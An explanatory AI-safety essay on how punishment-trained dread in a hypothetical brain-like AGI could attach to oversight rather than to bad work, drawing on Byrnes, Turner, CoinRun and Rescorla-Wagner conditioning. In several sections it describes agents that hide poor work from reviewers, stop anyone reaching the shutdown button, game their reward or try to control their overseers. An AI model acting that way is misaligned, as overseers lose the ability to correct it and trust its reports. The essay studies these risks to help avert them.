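# How learned anxiety in brain-like AGI could attach to the wrong things

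## What brain-like AGI is and why dread might be used to motivate it

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could do the full range of intellectual work people do and is built on the learning principles of the human brain. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes it as a yet-to-be-invented variation on actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a system with rewards and punishments. A model-based system also learns how the world works and plans with that knowledge. In an actor-critic system, one part proposes what to do, and another, the critic, learns from past rewards to judge the proposals.

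A brain-like AGI would need something to keep it working on jobs that take weeks or years. Dread of failure often keeps people working, and a designer could try to copy that. But a learned fear attaches to whatever the learning process happens to connect with punishment, which may be the person who checks the agent's work or the switch that shuts it off.

### Two subsystems and one decision

Byrnes divides the brain according to whether its parts learn their content within a lifetime, starting from random settings. In *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering* (revised 2026), he assigns more than 90% of the brain's volume, including the cortex, striatum and amygdala, to the Learning Subsystem. The rest, basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Genes fix its contents, which include rules such as getting goosebumps when cold, treating pain as bad, and treating food as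 good when hungry. Rules like the last two make up the reward function, which scores how good or bad things are right now. Those scores train the Learning Subsystem.

A student at a desk on a cold evening thinks of fetching a sweater from upstairs. The thought comes from the student's world model, which consists of learned concepts and predictions of what leads to what. Learned predictors, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, then predict which innate reactions the thought warrants. One of these predictions is about valence, the signal of how appealing or aversive the thought is. The Steering Subsystem combines the predictions with its own measurements, such as skin temperature, and issues the actual valence. If the valence is positive, the thought stays active and the student starts moving. If it is negative, the brain drops the thought and generates another, partly at random.

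While the student climbs the stairs to get a sweater, the innate circuits have no evidence of a benefit yet. They rely on the learned guess, which Byrnes calls defer-to-predictor mode, and the student keeps climbing. Once the sweater is on and the student's skin warms up, the reward can be based on the actual result. If the guess was off, a correction signal adjusts the Thought Assessors so that their guess is better the next time the student thinks of a sweater.

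A brain-like AGI learns in two ways. It improves its world model by comparing predictions with sensory input, and it adjusts its desires by comparing them with reward. In a person, hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala changes the world model but not desires, while finding a new hobby unexpectedly pleasant changes desires.

In the introduction to his *Valence series*, Byrnes writes that valence belongs to thoughts rather than to events or activities. The thought "going to the library, as I promised myself" may have positive valence and "sitting in that freezing library" negative valence, although it is the same library. An agent could therefore fear an inspection under one description and welcome it under another.

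In a brain-like AGI, the Steering Subsystem would be code. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) describes a slot for the reward function where programmers can put whatever they want. Human drives such as guilt or loyalty would be missing unless somebody worked out how they operate and added them. Programmers could also add a drive to increase a company's bank balance. But they cannot simply write "fear failing the exam" into the slot, because innate circuits have no direct access to learned concepts such as exams.

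### What dread is

Dread, or learned anxiety, is negative valence triggered now by the thought of a possible later event. Neither term implies that the agent is conscious. Pain researchers use "dread" more loosely. *Social discounting of pain* notes that some mean a bodily or subjective state, while others mean how much worse waiting makes an option. The paper itself defines dread purely by behaviour, as choosing to have the pain sooner.

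Pain is punishment in the present, which makes it easy to distinguish from dread in an experiment. In *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, 33 participants chose between moderately painful electric shocks at different delays. Of these, 26 preferred to get the same shock sooner, and they were willing to accept more pain to hasten it. The shock hurt as much at either delay, so they were trying to avoid the wait.

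Risk aversion is a preference about gambles. Someone who chooses a certain £40 over a coin toss for £100 is risk-averse, even though neither option involves a loss or has to feel bad. Dread can occur without a gamble, as it did when those participants dreaded a shock that was certain to come. In practice the two overlap, because uncertainty increases dread. Huang, Shang and colleagues (2017), in *Dread of uncertain pain*, found high anxiety in response to cues that were followed by a shock only half the time.

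Dread is hardest to distinguish from a calculated wish to avoid a bad outcome. Byrnes's distinction between real and imagined valence helps. A person's world model predicts feelings as well as sights and sounds, so they can judge "I would be furious if that happened" while being only mildly annoyed. Similarly, an agent could represent failure as very bad, and plan to avoid it, without finding the thought of failure aversive at that moment. In dread, the thought itself has real negative valence when it occurs, and only real valence can make the agent discard one thought and keep another.

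### Why a designer might want it

Suppose the student's exam is six weeks away. Reading a chapter tonight produces nothing that the reward function can score, whereas playing a game on the phone is rewarded at once, so something else has to motivate the reading. Pleasant anticipation could do it, since valence is forward-looking, and the thought "I'm on my way to passing" can motivate the student as the thought of the sweater did. Dread could also do it. If the thought of failing feels bad now, and opening the book makes it feel less bad, then the student is rewarded tonight for opening the book. Dread would appeal to a designer who wants to give an AGI a year-long engineering project, because it would penalize the AGI as soon as it neglected the work.

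Negative valence normally makes an agent discard a thought, and an agent that discarded every thought of failing would be calm and idle. According to Byrnes, people don't work this way because highly aversive thoughts come with physiological arousal, and a separate mechanism, involuntary attention, holds the mind on them even while valence pushes them away. A designer who wanted useful dread would presumably have to build a version of this mechanism too. With its attention stuck on the possible failure, the agent would settle on whatever thought made the failure feel less bad, which might be the thought of studying but might also be something else.

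Horned and Vanhée (2023) give an example of this problem in *Models of Anxiety for Agent Deliberation*. Alice has studied diligently for an exam and thinks unexpected questions are unlikely, but she is still very anxious because passing matters so much to her and she believes such questions would almost certainly make her fail. She may review past exams and find a topic she needs to work on. Or she may find the uncertainty unbearable and skip the exam, which ends her anxiety but abandons her goal. Both responses bring relief, so dread can reinforce either one.

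Timing is a second difficulty. In the model that best fitted the shock experiment, dread grows exponentially as the pain approaches. If dread of an exam followed the same curve, it would be faint six weeks out, when the designer most needs it, and rise steeply in the last few days. Extrapolating from electric shocks to exams is a stretch, but anyone who has crammed will recognise the pattern. A programmer could choose a flatter curve, but the agent would then be under strain the whole time.

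Engineers have already built simple relatives of dread. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) address a problem in which an agent learns to avoid a catastrophic state, forgets under its new policy that the state exists, and enters it again. They train a "fear model" to predict the probability of imminent catastrophe and subtract a penalty based on that prediction from the agent's training objective. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies a similar idea to self-driving, limiting the average level of anticipated danger. There are also hints of pathological anxiety. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) varied the threshold at which its fear signal switches on and obtained behaviour that it compares to anxiety disorders. In *A Transdiagnostic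 Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), an "anxiety" setting that penalises having a threat in view makes agents avoidant. All of this work uses fear to keep an agent away from something, rather than to keep it working on a long and tedious task.

Horned and Vanhée come nearest to proposing anxiety as a working part of an artificial agent. They suggest that it could signal when to be cautious and drive learning about threats, though much of their paper concerns software that takes account of anxiety in people. Nobody seems to have proposed dread as the motivator of a brain-like AGI, so it should count only as a design possibility. Dread may also arise without a designer intending it. On Byrnes's model, any reward function that punishes failure will train the Thought Assessors to give negative valence to thoughts that predict punishment, which is already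 dread.

Some writers on procrastination think that negative motivation works badly even in people. They argue that a threat mostly suppresses activity, as when somebody who has climbed a tree to escape a predator needs to sit still. On this view, fear of a deadline keeps people from working for a month, then becomes acute enough to force them to act, and they wrongly conclude that it was helping all along. Defenders of anxiety reply that a moderate twinge before a test sharpens attention and catches mistakes. Both positions rest largely on everyday cases, and they are compatible if the effect depends on how strong the anxiety is. Horned and Vanhée's review of the psychology is broadly consistent with this. They describe anxiety as adaptive, but avoidance as relieving it only in the short term and reinforcing false beliefs about the threat.

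### Misgeneralisation

A learned aversion misgeneralises when it applies to things that the designers did not mean it to cover. The term comes from research on goals. In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

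An agent that ignores the coin still often gets it by accident while running to the right through a level. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeated the test and found that the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper attributes this small difference to the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

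This is more interesting than an ordinary failure because the skill survived. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as an agent earning little of its training reward R in a new environment because it acts capably in a way that appears to optimise some other reward R′. Their formal test compares two explanations of the agent's path τ, that it is pursuing some goal and that it is running an arbitrary fixed policy. The agent has misgeneralised, rather than merely broken down, if reward is low and the goal explanation fits better on average (p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)).

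The result most relevant to brain-like AGI is a less famous one about the critic, the counterpart of the learned valence guess. Across 950 images from the game, the critic gave much higher value to the end of the level than to anywhere else, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. The learned judgement of what was good had therefore attached to the wrong object, even though the reward function was correct. The actor had also gone wrong, but in a different way. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent passed through it in all 114 trials in which it got there, leaving the spot the critic rated highest.

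More varied training helped a lot. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. This works when designers know which two features to separate, but it is harder to predict which feature an agent will learn to pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where a yellow line marked the reward, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents and found that they generally favoured shape over colour. They also found that values learned in a first stage of training persisted after a second stage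 with a different goal, which suggests that a bad fear may be hard to train away later.

Goal misgeneralisation is closely related to specification gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the usual distinction, attributing specification gaming to developers giving the system an imperfect proxy for what they wanted, and goal misgeneralisation to the system drawing the wrong general lesson from its training data. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes instead distinguishes them by whether the agent's desires are still updating. On his account, goal misgeneralisation results from desires failing to update, and specification gaming from desires updating towards a flawed reward function.

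Suppose the reward function punishes an agent whenever a reviewer marks its work as failed. Early on, the agent may come to dread reviewers in general. If updating stops there, the misplaced dread stays. If updating continues, the agent comes to dread what triggers the punishment, which is the failing mark rather than the bad work. It then has a reason to hide bad work from the reviewer. More training therefore shifts the problem from misgeneralisation towards specification gaming, and Byrnes says he has no elegant resolution. Specification gaming is also harder to see from outside, because an agent that games the specification scores well on the reward it trained on, whereas one that has misgeneralised scores poorly.

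### What kinds of evidence there are

The evidence is indirect because there is no brain-like AGI to test. Byrnes's model is a theory, and its central claim, that the cortex learns from scratch, is contested. He lists connectionist neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly as broadly agreeing with him and evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker as disagreeing. If the evolutionary psychologists are right, human fears start out with more built-in content than Byrnes allows, and a brain-like agent might need some of that content too.

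Experiments on fear learning in animals and people apply to brain-like AGI only as far as its designers copy the brain mechanisms involved. Findings about how a predictor learns from punishment plausibly transfer, but findings that depend on shame or on wanting approval are much less likely to, because Byrnes expects those drives to be absent by default.

Agents like the ones in CoinRun share the actor-critic design and show that a critic can attach value to the wrong thing even when the reward is correct. But they are small networks that react to pixels, with no world model for thinking about the future, and in these experiments they mostly pursued rewards. The experiments therefore don't show how often a fear would attach to the wrong thing in an agent that can reason about where its fears came from.

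Language models are the most capable systems available for study, but they are probably the worst guide to learned anxiety in brain-like AGI. Byrnes argues that nobody can extrapolate from them to brain-like AGI, because their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text. He overstates the difference, since Brown and Young note that developers now also put frontier models through several stages of reinforcement learning. Still, a language model that conceals a mistake may only be reproducing what people write about mistakes, without having learned any aversion.

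## Why a built-in circuit cannot name an abstract thing to fear

A newborn's brain already has the circuits that will later make a student feel sick at the thought of failing an exam, but it has no concept of an exam. A brain-like AGI would start out similarly. Its programmers would write the reward function before training, but the agent would form the concept "failing the project" only later, as it learned about its work. The programmers would therefore have to write a punishment for something the agent could not yet think about.

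### Concepts without addresses

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner compares the genome to a designer who wants an AI to value trees. The designer may be confident that the AI will develop a concept of a tree much like a person's. But before training, nobody can write a program that reads the AI's internal activity and counts the trees the AI believes exist, because nobody knows which circuits will represent trees, or in what form. Turner thinks genes likewise cannot specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, someone is thinking about death, so they cannot produce a fear of death that way. He rules out built-in detectors for thoughts about seeking power, cheating on a partner or falling for a scam for the same reason.

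Genes or programmers fix the innate circuitry before learning starts. Abstract concepts form during learning, and where and how they are encoded depends on the individual's experience. Nobody knows in advance where a particular concept will be, so nobody can build in a connection to it.

Genes can still build in fears of simpler things. Signals from the eye travel through cells in predictable places, and Turner has no objection to genes wiring a detector to those cells. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes describes a mouse that runs away when a dark shape expands overhead, which is often a swooping bird. The mouse's visual cortex may also learn to recognise expanding dark shapes, but the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will do it. The escape circuit therefore uses the superior colliculus, a separate and mostly innate visual processor in the brainstem.

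Researchers can set off this reaction with no bird present. In experiments described by the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, mice ran for shelter from an expanding shadow, then learned to stay calm after repeated exposure did them no harm. University of Colorado Boulder's *Jump scare science* (2025) similarly reports that mice froze and then fled to a shelter on the first day, but were barely bothered by the shadow by the third. Much of a brain region that had helped trigger the fear response on the first day had also gone quiet. The built-in part of the fear responds to a pattern of light whether or not the pattern means danger, and the mouse has to learn whether it does.

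Turner argues that human concern for others does not depend much on a circuit that finds the concept "person" by its position relative to areas that process edges and shapes. Such a circuit would work only if the concept ended up in roughly the same place in everyone. His evidence is that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas, yet have ordinary concern for others. A circuit that relied on the usual location would miss the concept in their brains, and they would lose whatever concern depended on it.

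This argument works well against fixed locations but less well against some cleverer search that evolution might have found. Turner first put the chance that the genome has direct access to several interesting mental events at about 4%, then raised it to 8%, and later lowered it to 3%. He lowered it partly because of a 1950s argument that chicks' pecking, which looks like pure instinct, grows out of movements they develop inside the egg. These figures are one researcher's guesses, and the argument here doesn't need them to be exact.

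### Symbol grounding

People do have strong innate reactions to abstract things, so learned concepts must somehow connect to innate circuits. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), Byrnes imagines an acquaintance, Rita, making a remark about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. His understanding of the remark is a pattern of activity in his learned world model that draws on what he knows about Rita, politics and how people hint at things. The hurt he feels comes from an innate circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem, and that circuit represents none of this.

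Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, a term that an essay in Asterisk magazine traces to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. The world model is full of unlabelled symbols, and something has to connect them to the right innate reactions. Learning alone doesn't explain this, because a learning algorithm needs a signal that indicates when its guess was right, and the innate circuits have to compute that signal without understanding what the symbols mean.

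Byrnes's solution is that the signal can be very crude, as in gosling imprinting. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling learns to follow a conspicuous object, which is almost always its mother but can be a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a simple visual detector in the brainstem fires at anything vaguely like a mother. Each firing trains a learned predictor to give a high "mother" score to whatever the gosling is seeing. Training stops when the critical period ends, and the predictor continues to recognise that particular goose in much more detail than the detector could. Byrnes says he hasn't read deeply about imprinting and offers this as practice in thinking about the algorithms.

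### The fellow-human detector

Byrnes thinks people have a similar detector for other people (conspecifics). It consists of rough built-in rules for recognising faces, voices and human touch. When one of these rules fires, it labels whatever the person is thinking about as involving a human. A learned predictor adjusts until it gives the same label by itself. It can then respond to a letter from a friend, or to the memory of one, with no face or voice present.

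But when the predictor responds to the thought of an absent friend, the built-in rules detect nobody. If the brain treated this as an error each time, it would gradually train the predictor to ignore everyone who wasn't in the room. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes proposes that the predictor's learning rate drops to zero when no human is present, so it still responds to thoughts of people but doesn't learn from them. He uses this to explain why somebody can care about the suffering of distant aliens who have no faces and whom nobody will ever meet.

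The labelling method also works without specifying in advance where the brain will store a concept, because the label goes to whatever concept is active. Someone who has never seen a face still hears voices and feels touch, and these can label the concept "person" just as well.

The same detector can also trigger fear. Byrnes sketches how a small child might come to fear strangers and then stop fearing a particular one. By default, signs of an unfamiliar adult close by trigger fear, and the child's predictors learn to expect it. If the adult stays a while and brings out a fun toy, the fear subsides and the predictors learn to expect play instead. The next time this adult visits, the built-in detector fires as before, but the learned prediction of safety outweighs it. Byrnes doesn't feel strongly that this happens in humans either.

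The detector produces both false positives and false negatives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes worries that an AGI with a copy of it might care about the welfare of teddy bears, or be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria. He also points out that motivation affects where the boundary falls, since people can shut out someone whose suffering is unpleasant to think about. An agent might therefore learn to exclude from a category the things its designers most wanted it to include.

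### From a spider to an exam

Byrnes counts spiders among the things people react to innately. Suppose a spider runs across a student's desk while the student is daydreaming about Taylor Swift. Built-in visual rules detect the spider and trigger a jolt of fear. A learned predictor did not predict the jolt, so it adjusts to predict fear in response to what the student is thinking about. After enough of these adjustments, the thought "there are probably spiders in the shed" can produce some fear in defer-to-predictor mode, even when no spider is visible.

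This could easily have made the student afraid of Taylor Swift. Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) proposes that the brainstem prevents it by controlling attention and the rate of learning. The spider pulls the student's attention away from the daydream, so "spider" is the active concept when the predictor updates. The protection is imperfect. In a discussion of the work, Byrnes accepts that if the spider lands on an exercise bike, the student will become a little afraid of the bike too, and that how afraid depends on how the brain divides the blame between the spider and the bike.

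Failing an exam has no shape or sound that a brainstem circuit could detect, so fear of it has to develop through a longer chain of events. For example, a parent might shout at a child who brings home a bad mark. The shouting triggers an innate reaction while the child is thinking about the mark, among other things, and the thought of a bad mark becomes frightening. Byrnes thinks people can also develop such fears in a subtler way. Imagining a parent's disappointment weakly activates the predictors that respond to one's own disappointment, and an innate circuit can react to that faint signal without representing exams or parents. He calls this a transient empathetic simulation. By default, a brain-like AGI would lack this mechanism.

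In this way, a few innate rules could produce many fears. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that describing people's innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions.

The mouse experiments support the existence of crude innate triggers, but they don't show a trigger teaching a predictor to respond to a thought. The essay in Asterisk is sympathetic to Byrnes but describes his theory as far from validated in its details. It also describes a computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) that uses the general method. In the model, a simple detector for one object moving another labels the likely mover as a hand. The system can then work out where people are looking by using a second detector that draws attention to faces and the assumption that eyes tend to look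 towards hands. This is still far from explaining fear of failure, but it shows how crude labels can lead to a concept that no built-in detector could recognise.

### What a programmer can measure

Programmers can put whatever they want in the reward function, but the code needs an input, and no sensor detects that "the project has failed". *Two subsystems* lists doing whatever the human supervisor wants as one drive a programmer might dream up, but adds that no one knows how to implement it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says that the goals he has some idea how to install are simple or concrete concepts, goals with an immediate ground truth to check against, and goals that concern people's feelings.

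Suppose a company wants its agent to dread failing a software project. The company has to choose something measurable to punish, and each obvious choice differs from what it has in mind.

| Trigger | What it measures | What the designers meant |
|---|---|---|
| A failed test | The program's output differed from the output the test expected | The software doesn't do its job |
| A low rating | A reviewer entered a low number after seeing some of the work | The work is bad |
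| A pressed button | Something closed the switch | A supervisor decided that the agent had behaved badly |

Any of these triggers can punish an agent that has done nothing wrong, because the test may contain a mistake, the reviewer may be in a hurry, or somebody may press the button by accident. The triggers can also miss real failures. A program can pass every test and still crash when a customer uses it. A rating partly measures how convincing the work is, and Byrnes notes that AGI safety specialists disagree about each other's plans all the time, so some of them must find bad plans convincing. An agent can also avoid punishment by stopping anyone from reaching the button.

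Waiting longer before judging an agent's answer may not help. Byrnes considers an agent that single-mindedly pursues people's approval of its answer. If short-term approval counts, the agent will try to please and persuade them, but if only their eventual approval counts, he expects something worse, because the agent has a reason to take control of them.

These triggers differ from the spider detector in two ways that make misgeneralisation more likely. First, a spider is in view when its detector fires, whereas a project may have gone wrong weeks before anyone runs the test. Second, the spider detector responds to the spider itself, or at least to its shape, while the company's triggers respond to people checking the agent's work. At the moment of punishment, the agent may well be thinking about the test, the reviewer or the button, and so could learn to fear oversight.

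A programmer could have the reward function call a second, already trained AI to read the agent's work and judge whether the project has failed. This is an advantage over biology, because no innate circuit in the brain can read a report. But the second AI can only judge the information it receives. If it relies on the agent's own progress reports, the reward function will punish failures that the agent reports frankly and may overlook those it describes favorably.

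### Ways round the argument

One proponent of evolutionary psychology, writing for Edge, describes many evolved instincts with built-in content, specialised for problems such as forming coalitions, bargaining and avoiding incest. If this is right, Turner is wrong about people, but this would be of limited help to an AGI designer, because a world model that starts from random settings has no such content unless somebody knows how to write it.

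A commenter on Turner's post suggests that designers could give the agent a coarse world model that already contains the concepts on which its reward depends, and let learning refine it. The designers would then know from the start where the agent represents "person" or "task". This would weaken the argument as it applies to machines, though the agent would be less brain-like in Byrnes's sense. The commenter also concedes that we don't yet know when such an agent could learn successfully.

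Prepared fears, such as those of snakes and spiders, are fears that evolution has made especially easy to acquire. According to another commenter, evolutionary psychologists used to say that people had a hardwired fear of these animals, but more recent research suggests that people pay extra attention to snake-like and spider-like shapes, so those shapes are more often in mind when something frightening happens. The commenter names no studies, so this is weak evidence of the field's current view. Both accounts are compatible with Turner's argument, because built-in vision can detect a shape. But project failure has no particular shape, so neither account would give an agent a built-in fear of it. A designer could still use a similar attentional bias, for example by making the agent attend to the faulty code whenever a test fails.

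A different objection is that Turner's account starts too late in evolution, because animals had systems for controlling hunger and avoiding danger long before they had a cortex. On this view, the cortex learned partly by predicting the bodily signals those systems produce, so its concepts were tied to them from the beginning. Thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon would then trigger the body's fear response without a circuit having to locate the concept. Turner replied that he expects some of this to happen, but asked for evidence that it extends to abstract concepts. The objection is plausible for people, but it gives little reason to expect the same in a software agent, which has no body unless its designers provide some equivalent.

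The idea of picking out a concept by examples suits machines much better. One commenter imagines a genome that stores a few pictures of trees and, once the brain has matured, searches for the neuron that responds to them most strongly. The commenter doesn't believe genes do this with trees, but programmers could do something very similar by showing a trained agent thousands of records of failed projects and looking for the internal activity that the records have in common. The commenter thinks this probably works for many current neural networks, but doubts it would keep working for a superintelligent system whose concepts might be very unlike human ones.

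Programmers can also train an agent first, find out where its concepts ended up, and then write code for that agent and every copy of it, whereas genes have to specify a brain before it develops. Turner's argument applies in full only to a reward function written before training.

Byrnes has proposed doing this with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. In the plan he describes in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, the designers would find a concept such as "human flourishing" in the trained agent and edit the critic to make it strongly desirable. They would then limit further learning so that the desire could not fade. The same edit with the sign reversed could attach dread directly to "failing the project", with no test or button involved. Byrnes has become more pessimistic about the plan since he published it in 2023. A summary of his revised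 introductory series lists scale, continual learning and competitive pressure as unsolved problems for relying on interpretability alone.

Continual learning partly restores Turner's problem, because an agent that keeps learning may change a concept after somebody has found and labelled it. It is unclear how quickly this would happen. Byrnes points out that adults can still understand memories from decades ago, which suggests the brain's concepts stay fairly stable after early childhood. An AGI's concepts might be less stable if it learned much faster than a person, or about much stranger things.

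## How punishment teaches an agent which concept to fear

Suppose a company wants its software agent to dread doing poor work, and punishes it whenever a reviewer gives its code a low rating. When the punishment arrives, the agent may be thinking about the errors in the code, the reviewer, the deadline and the rating form. The punishment is only a number, so it doesn't single out the errors. A process called credit assignment determines which of these concepts the agent learns to dread.

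Byrnes proposes that, as a first approximation, the blame goes to whatever thought is active when the punishment arrives. People don't choose where credit or blame goes. Someone who unexpectedly wins a prize may end up feeling better about hard work, or about the underwear they wore that day. Byrnes gives no exact formula, but the Rescorla-Wagner model, which psychologists published in 1972, is a suitable one.

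### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, were concerned with how an animal learns that a signal, such as a tone, predicts an event, such as a shock. Applied to an agent's thoughts, their rule has two parts. The first gives the valence V of a thought:

V = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if concept i is present in the thought and 0 if it is absent, and wᵢ is the valence the agent has learned for that concept. The second part gives the change in each wᵢ once the actual outcome r arrives:

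Δwᵢ = α(r − V)xᵢ

The learning rate α is a small positive number. An absent concept has xᵢ = 0, so it gets no blame. A present concept gets blame in proportion to the prediction error, r − V, the gap between what happened and what the whole thought predicted. Navarro, in *RW1972*, calls this learning from global error. Because all the concepts in a thought share one error, they compete. If one of them already predicts the punishment in full, the error is zero and the agent learns nothing about the others.

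*Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model* notes that this formula is equivalent to the Widrow-Hoff delta rule, a standard way of training simple neural networks. The rule reduces the squared error ½(r − V)² by gradient descent. The slope of that error with respect to wᵢ is −(r − V)xᵢ, so a small step downhill changes wᵢ by α(r − V)xᵢ. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* also explains conditioning as gradient-based learning. The rule is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a Thought Assessor, which Byrnes expects to learn by gradient descent or something similar.

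*The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) lists applications of the rule well beyond rats, including to how people learn categories and judge correlations. But the rule has well-documented failures as well as successes, so it is best treated here as the simplest version of an idea that a real brain-like AGI would implement in a more complicated form.

The rule changes the weights only when an outcome arrives, so information alone barely changes them. Byrnes has never taken cocaine and is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, yet he feels mostly neutral about the thought of taking it. Similarly, an agent could believe a company that says it doesn't object to reviews, and still dread them.

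### Poor work and review

Let P stand for poor work and O for oversight, meaning a reviewer looks at the work. The agent receives a punishment of −1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Suppose that all four combinations of P and O are equally common, that the agent has no other relevant concepts, and that both weights start at zero.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first review of poor work produces an error of −1 and moves both weights to −0.1. Next, a reviewer looks at good work and no punishment follows. The agent expected −0.1 and got 0, so the weight for review rises to −0.09. Then the agent does poor work that nobody reviews, and the weight for poor work rises to −0.09 too. When a reviewer next finds poor work, the agent predicts −0.18, the error is −0.82, and both weights fall to −0.172.

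The weights settle where these pushes cancel out. Half the time, poor work goes unreviewed and the error is 0 − w_P. The other half, it is reviewed and the error is −1 − w_P − w_O. These errors must sum to zero, so 2w_P + w_O = −1. The same reasoning for review gives w_P + 2w_O = −1, so w_P and w_O must both be −1/3.

The agent therefore dreads review exactly as much as it dreads poor work, although nobody ever punished it for good work that a reviewer had seen. The two get equal weight because both are present every time the agent is punished. The figure of −1/3 depends on the mix of cases, which designers can change, and on leaving out a constant term (a baseline present in every thought). With a constant term, the baseline settles at +1/4 and the weights on review and poor work are still equal, at −1/2 each.

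### Getting caught

Suppose the agent also has a third concept, "reviewed poor work" (in other words, getting caught), which is present only when both P and O are. Psychologists call this kind of element a configural cue.

With this concept available, the agent can predict every case correctly. Neither poor work alone nor review alone brings punishment, so w_P and w_O must both be 0, and the joint concept's weight must be the full −1.

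If the agent forms the joint concept only after the other two weights have settled at −1/3, the blame shifts to the joint concept gradually. At first only the new weight changes on average, because the pushes on the old ones still cancel. As the new weight becomes more negative, the agent predicts punishment more accurately when it gets caught, so those occasions push the old weights down less. The unpunished cases then pull the old weights back to zero.

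| Situation | Punishment | Valence with P and O only | Valence with the joint concept | Valence the designers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good work, no review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good work, review | 0 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor work, no review | 0 | −1/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Poor work, review | −1 | −2/3 | −1 | −1 |

Neither agent has learned exactly what the designers wanted. The agent with coarse concepts dislikes review even when its work is good, so it always has a reason to avoid reviewers. But it also has some dread of poor work that nobody will ever see, which is part of what the designers wanted. The agent with the sharper concept doesn't mind having its good work reviewed, but it also doesn't mind doing poor work that nobody will see.

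When either agent faces a review of poor work, it gets as much relief from escaping the review as from improving the work. That relief is 1/3 for the agent with coarse concepts and 1 for the other agent. The choice then depends on which option is easier, and hiding a bad file usually takes less effort than fixing it.

A more capable agent probably won't stay in the coarse state for long. "Getting caught" helps predict things like the low rating and the reviewer's comments, so an agent with a good world model would be likely to form the concept whether or not anybody meant it to. Its dread would then follow the punishment's trigger more closely, but that trigger was never quite what the company cared about. Byrnes expects continued updating to cause this shift towards specification gaming.

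### Blocking

The order in which an agent learns things can matter because concepts compete for a shared error. The classic evidence comes from *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (1967), for which psychologist Leon Kamin trained hungry rats to press a bar for food, then gave them a three-minute signal (a light, a noise or both) that ended in a brief electric shock. He measured fear by how much the signal reduced their pressing. If a rat pressed A times in the three minutes before the signal and B times during it, the ratio B/(A + B) is 0.50 when the signal has no effect and falls toward 0 as the rat presses less during the signal.

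Rats that received eight shocks after the light and noise together were very afraid of the light alone, with a median ratio of 0.05. A second group first received 16 shocks after the noise alone, then the same eight after the pair. These rats hardly reacted to the light, with a ratio of 0.45. Rats shocked only after the noise scored 0.44, so the eight pairings of light and shock apparently taught the second group nothing about the light. Kamin called this blocking. The groups were small, with 8 to 20 rats each, but he used more than 1,000 rats in all and found the effect easy to reproduce. Other researchers have since found it in people, pigeons, fish and honeybees.

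The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts this result. After 16 trials the noise fully predicts the shock, so r − V is zero when the light is added, and the rats don't learn to fear the light. The rule also predicts that more of the same training won't change this. In a companion paper, *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, Kamin tripled the number of shocks that followed the pair, and the ratio for the light was still 0.45. When he cut the earlier training with the noise to four trials, the rats had not fully learned to fear the noise before the light was added. They then learned some fear of the light, and its ratio was 0.26.

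The software agent could run into this early in training. A message from a reviewer is easy to recognise, while telling good code from bad takes a lot of learning, and a beginner's work is nearly always poor. The agent might therefore learn to dread review at close to −1 before it had any concept of poor work. Once that concept formed, the agent would already fully expect every punishment, so it would not learn to fear poor work.

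Blocking lasts only while the old fear keeps making correct predictions. Once the agent gets through a review without punishment, its prediction is wrong and the weights start to change. If the four situations then become equally common, both weights settle at −1/3, whatever the agent learned first. Byrnes similarly says that credit assignment has a "finders keepers" character, in which the first good predictor stays in place until a better one comes along.

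Kamin's rats noticed that something was different when the light first came on with the noise. Of 153 rats that had learned to fear the noise, 106 pressed the bar relatively more at that point, and only 17 pressed less. This ruled out Kamin's first idea, that the noise held the rats' attention so firmly that they never noticed the light, at least for the light's first appearance. The agent might likewise know that its work is poor and still feel no dread about it.

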